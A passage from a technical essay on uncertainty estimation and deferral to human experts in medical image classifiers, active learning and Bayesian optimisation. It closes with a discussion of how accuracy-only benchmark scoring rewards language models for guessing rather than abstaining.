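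The network was about 87% accurate at detecting mild or worse disease. Referring the most uncertain 20% of the photographs raised its accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.927 with no referral to 0.947 with 20% referred and 0.956 with 30%. The uncertainty also matched a kind of ambiguity that doctors recognise. At one cutoff, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the rest.

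Leibig and colleagues compared this with the ordinary output of the same network, with dropout switched off. Referral by softmax confidence improved the AUC less, and for mild disease it did worse than random referral until about 30% of cases were referred. They also fitted a GP classifier to the features in the network's last hidden layer. It matched the Bayesian network when no cases were referred but did worse at every referral rate above zero. They suspect this was due to the Laplace approximation, which they used because expectation propagation failed to converge.

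They concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary for their results. However, the AUC of the remaining cases can be a poor guide to the value of referral. Suppose 100 patients have these predicted probabilities of disease:

| Patients | True state | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ill | 0.60 |
| 2 | Ill | 0.01 |
| 10 | Healthy | 0.55 |
| 80 | Healthy | 0.10 |

The classifier is 88% accurate and has an AUC of 0.80. If it refers the 18 patients with probabilities near 0.5, accuracy on the rest rises to 97.6%, but AUC on the rest falls to zero because the two remaining ill patients rank below everyone else. Using softmax confidence to choose referrals could therefore prevent many errors even if it looks worse than random by AUC.

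Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, reported accuracy as well. They trained a 50-layer network with each of several methods on photographs from the United States, and tested it on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs came from different equipment and were noisier. Some of the accuracies on the cases that the network kept were:

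| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |

On the Indian photographs, mean-field inference is 2.1 points less accurate than MAP when both networks answer every case, but 4.5 points more accurate on the cases that remain after each refers half to a doctor. This makes it a real example of classifier B. Per 1,000 photographs, the MAP network makes 138 errors if it answers everything and 62 if it refers half, while the mean-field network makes 159 and about 40. If the only options are answering everything and referring half, the mean-field network is the better choice when a referral counts as less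 than about 0.20 of an error, and the MAP network is better above that.

On the US photographs, the mean-field network was less accurate than the MAP network, with or without referral. Band and colleagues tuned these models on US data only, as a hospital would have to if it did not know what change to expect. A hospital that used the same data to choose between the two would reject the mean-field network, which later did better. The deep ensemble was a safer choice because it beat the MAP network in all four columns.

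The MAP network's referrals on Indian photographs were hardly better than random. After it referred 70% of them, its accuracy on the rest was 85.4%, slightly below its accuracy with no referral, whereas the mean-field network reached 92.7%. Before referral, the MAP network's AUC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, so someone who checked only that AUC might have concluded that the network was safe to use.

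Another test excluded severe cases from training and used only severe cases for testing. After referring about half the cases, Monte Carlo dropout classified all the rest correctly. The MAP network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. Other variational methods did worse than the MAP network.

Dropout's advantage may also come from how the networks were trained. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the benchmark's ordinary network was trained without dropout, so the comparison mixes the effects of averaging and training. When they trained every method with the same dropout, on the same US photographs and others, the advantage was no longer consistent. In *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (2025), the choice of approximation affected accuracy considerably, with 97.68% for Monte Carlo dropout and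 94.23% for mean-field inference.

### Other diagnoses

Results elsewhere in medicine are similarly mixed. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Monte Carlo dropout improved the performance of three networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. It brought no significant gain for melanoma, the lesion doctors most want to catch, and prediction time grew with the number of sampled passes.

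In *Enhancing Electrocardiography Data Classification Confidence*, Nnyaba, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a GP classifier for heart signals, which uses only each signal's nearest neighbours, against random forests, a small convolutional network and other methods. They report that the GP was the best at making confident predictions, and they used its posterior to pick out ambiguous heartbeats for an expert. They kept the convolutional network simple to save computation, so the comparison does not show how the GP would fare against the strongest networks.

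### Breast screening

Many screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. Most images show no cancer and radiologists are scarce, so even partial automation could save a lot of work.

Dutch researchers tested a deferral rule on 41,469 past mammography examinations, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI decided alone when it was certain and otherwise left the case to two radiologists. The researchers chose the cutoffs on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of examinations alone. The rule detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and the share of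 women called back for more tests was also nearly the same. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the cases it was certain about and 0.87 on the others.

The study gives little support to Bayesian averaging in particular. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a trade press summary, says that the researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty, based either on Monte Carlo dropout or on the network's probability output. The simpler measures did at least as well as those that needed more computation. The best was the entropy of the mean cancer probability in the most suspicious region. With two outcomes, this entropy depends only on the mean, so it doesn't show whether the samples disagreed.

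A rule that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists the highest-scoring examinations had to send 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading, compared with 61.9% for the new rule. Part of this difference may come from letting the AI call women back on its own, because the cancers it finds that way can make up for some that it dismisses. An AI that is only allowed to dismiss cases cannot make up for those missed cancers.

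An earlier study by the same group, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), randomly skipped layers of a network to get several predictions for each of 6,477 suspicious regions. It ranked the regions by the variance of the predictions, which measures their disagreement, and separately by the entropy of their average. In the half ranked most certain, the network found 96.9% of the malignant regions when ranked by variance and 97.1% when ranked by entropy, so measuring disagreement did not improve the result.

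Two prospective studies from March 2026 show what deferral can achieve in clinics, though neither result compares Bayesian and ordinary confidence. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra human reading. Doctors called back 55 of these women and found 11 additional cancers; the other 44 women did not have cancer. An ordinary reading takes about 59 seconds, and about 90% of the extra readings were no slower, so finding each additional cancer took roughly two hours of reading time.

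In the other study, the AI excluded about two-thirds of examinations from human reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and the share of women called back rose by almost exactly as much. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an unnecessary recall is compared with a missed cancer, which accuracy does not measure.

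### Training for the costs

With an exact posterior and a correct model, a classifier can compute its probabilities without considering the losses from different mistakes, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. But an approximate posterior has errors, and some affect decisions more than others. Loss-calibrated inference therefore adds the expected utility of the decisions to the training objective, so that the approximation is most accurate where mistakes cause large losses.

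Ghoshal and Tucker (2022), in *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, applied this to chest X-rays with four possible labels: normal, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and Covid-19. They compared it with a standard network and with one whose training loss gave some classes extra weight:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 0.20 | 13.3% |
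| Weighted training loss | 74.1% | 0.16 | 4.7% |
| Loss-calibrated Bayesian | 80.9% | 0.12 | 7.0% |

The loss-calibrated network's decisions had the lowest expected loss, even though its ECE was not the lowest. But its expected loss fell roughly in line with its error rate, so most of the gain probably came from higher accuracy, not from taking better account of how harmful each error is. The evidence is also limited because only 68 of the 5,941 images showed Covid-19, which leaves about 14 for the test set. It is also unclear whether the standard network was Bayesian, because the results table labels it as Bayesian and the figures label it as an ordinary network.

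A related method rewards a classifier for being right when certain and uncertain when wrong. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, defined the score

$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}{n_{AC} + n_{AU} + n_{IC} + n_{IU}},$$

where $n_{AC}$ counts the accurate and certain answers, $n_{IU}$ the inaccurate and uncertain ones, and the other two terms the remaining combinations. They added a smooth version of this score to the training loss of a variational network and report better calibration than existing methods on images that differ from the training set.

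AvU penalises an unnecessary doubt as heavily as a confident mistake. For a fixed number of errors, this is equivalent to assuming a deferral cost of 0.5, which is too high when a second opinion costs little. If A is certain of everything, it gets the best score, 0.95, compared with 0.92 for B and 0.916 for C, even though A has the highest cost at $c = 0.2$.

### Choosing the next example

Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage when a system chooses which data to collect next. In active learning, labels are expensive, so the classifier selects which examples people should label. The best examples are usually those where a label would settle a disagreement between plausible models, rather than those that are inherently ambiguous.

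Band and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\bigr]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the averages run over the sampled networks. For both of the inputs in the previous section whose averaged probability was 0.6, the total is 0.67. The disagreement is zero where all three networks gave 0.6, and 0.37 where they gave 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05, so a labeller's time is better spent on the second input.

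Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) tested such rules with Monte Carlo dropout in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. On handwritten digits, random selection needed more than 800 labelled images to reach 5% error, while the best rule, which chose the images whose averaged prediction was least confident, needed about 300. Choosing by disagreement took slightly more labels, so even here most of the benefit did not depend on separating ignorance from noise.

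Bayesian optimisation applies the same idea to finding the best setting of something that is slow to test, such as a network's learning rate. A Gaussian process predicts the result of each untried setting, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $b$ is the best result so far, the expected improvement from trying a setting is

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - b)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - b}{\sigma},$$

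where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. One setting has a predicted accuracy of 90.1%, give or take 0.1 points, and another 88%, give or take 3 points. Their expected improvements are 0.11 and 0.45 points, so the second is the better one to try, although its predicted accuracy is lower. A method that predicted only the mean would choose the first. The GP usually has few data points here, so exact inference is affordable. Its small loss of accuracy as a predictor, if any, matters much less than whether its error bars point to promising settings.

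### Leaderboards that reward guessing

A leaderboard that lists only accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, which corresponds to $c = 1$ in the deferral rule. Since the probability of error can never exceed 1, abstaining never improves the expected score. If B abstained on its 100 doubtful cases, its score would drop from 94% to 88%, even though its users would be better off.

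Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI. They argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because most benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a model that guesses outscores one that admits it does not know. Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target $t$. A right answer would earn one point, no answer would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is then positive only when

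$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

With $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses four points, and the scoring matches a deferral cost of 0.2. On the 1,000 cases, A would score 750, B 800 and C 815, the same ranking from worst to best as by their costs.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points more accurate, but the newer one is the better choice unless abstaining is at least 96% as bad as giving a wrong answer.
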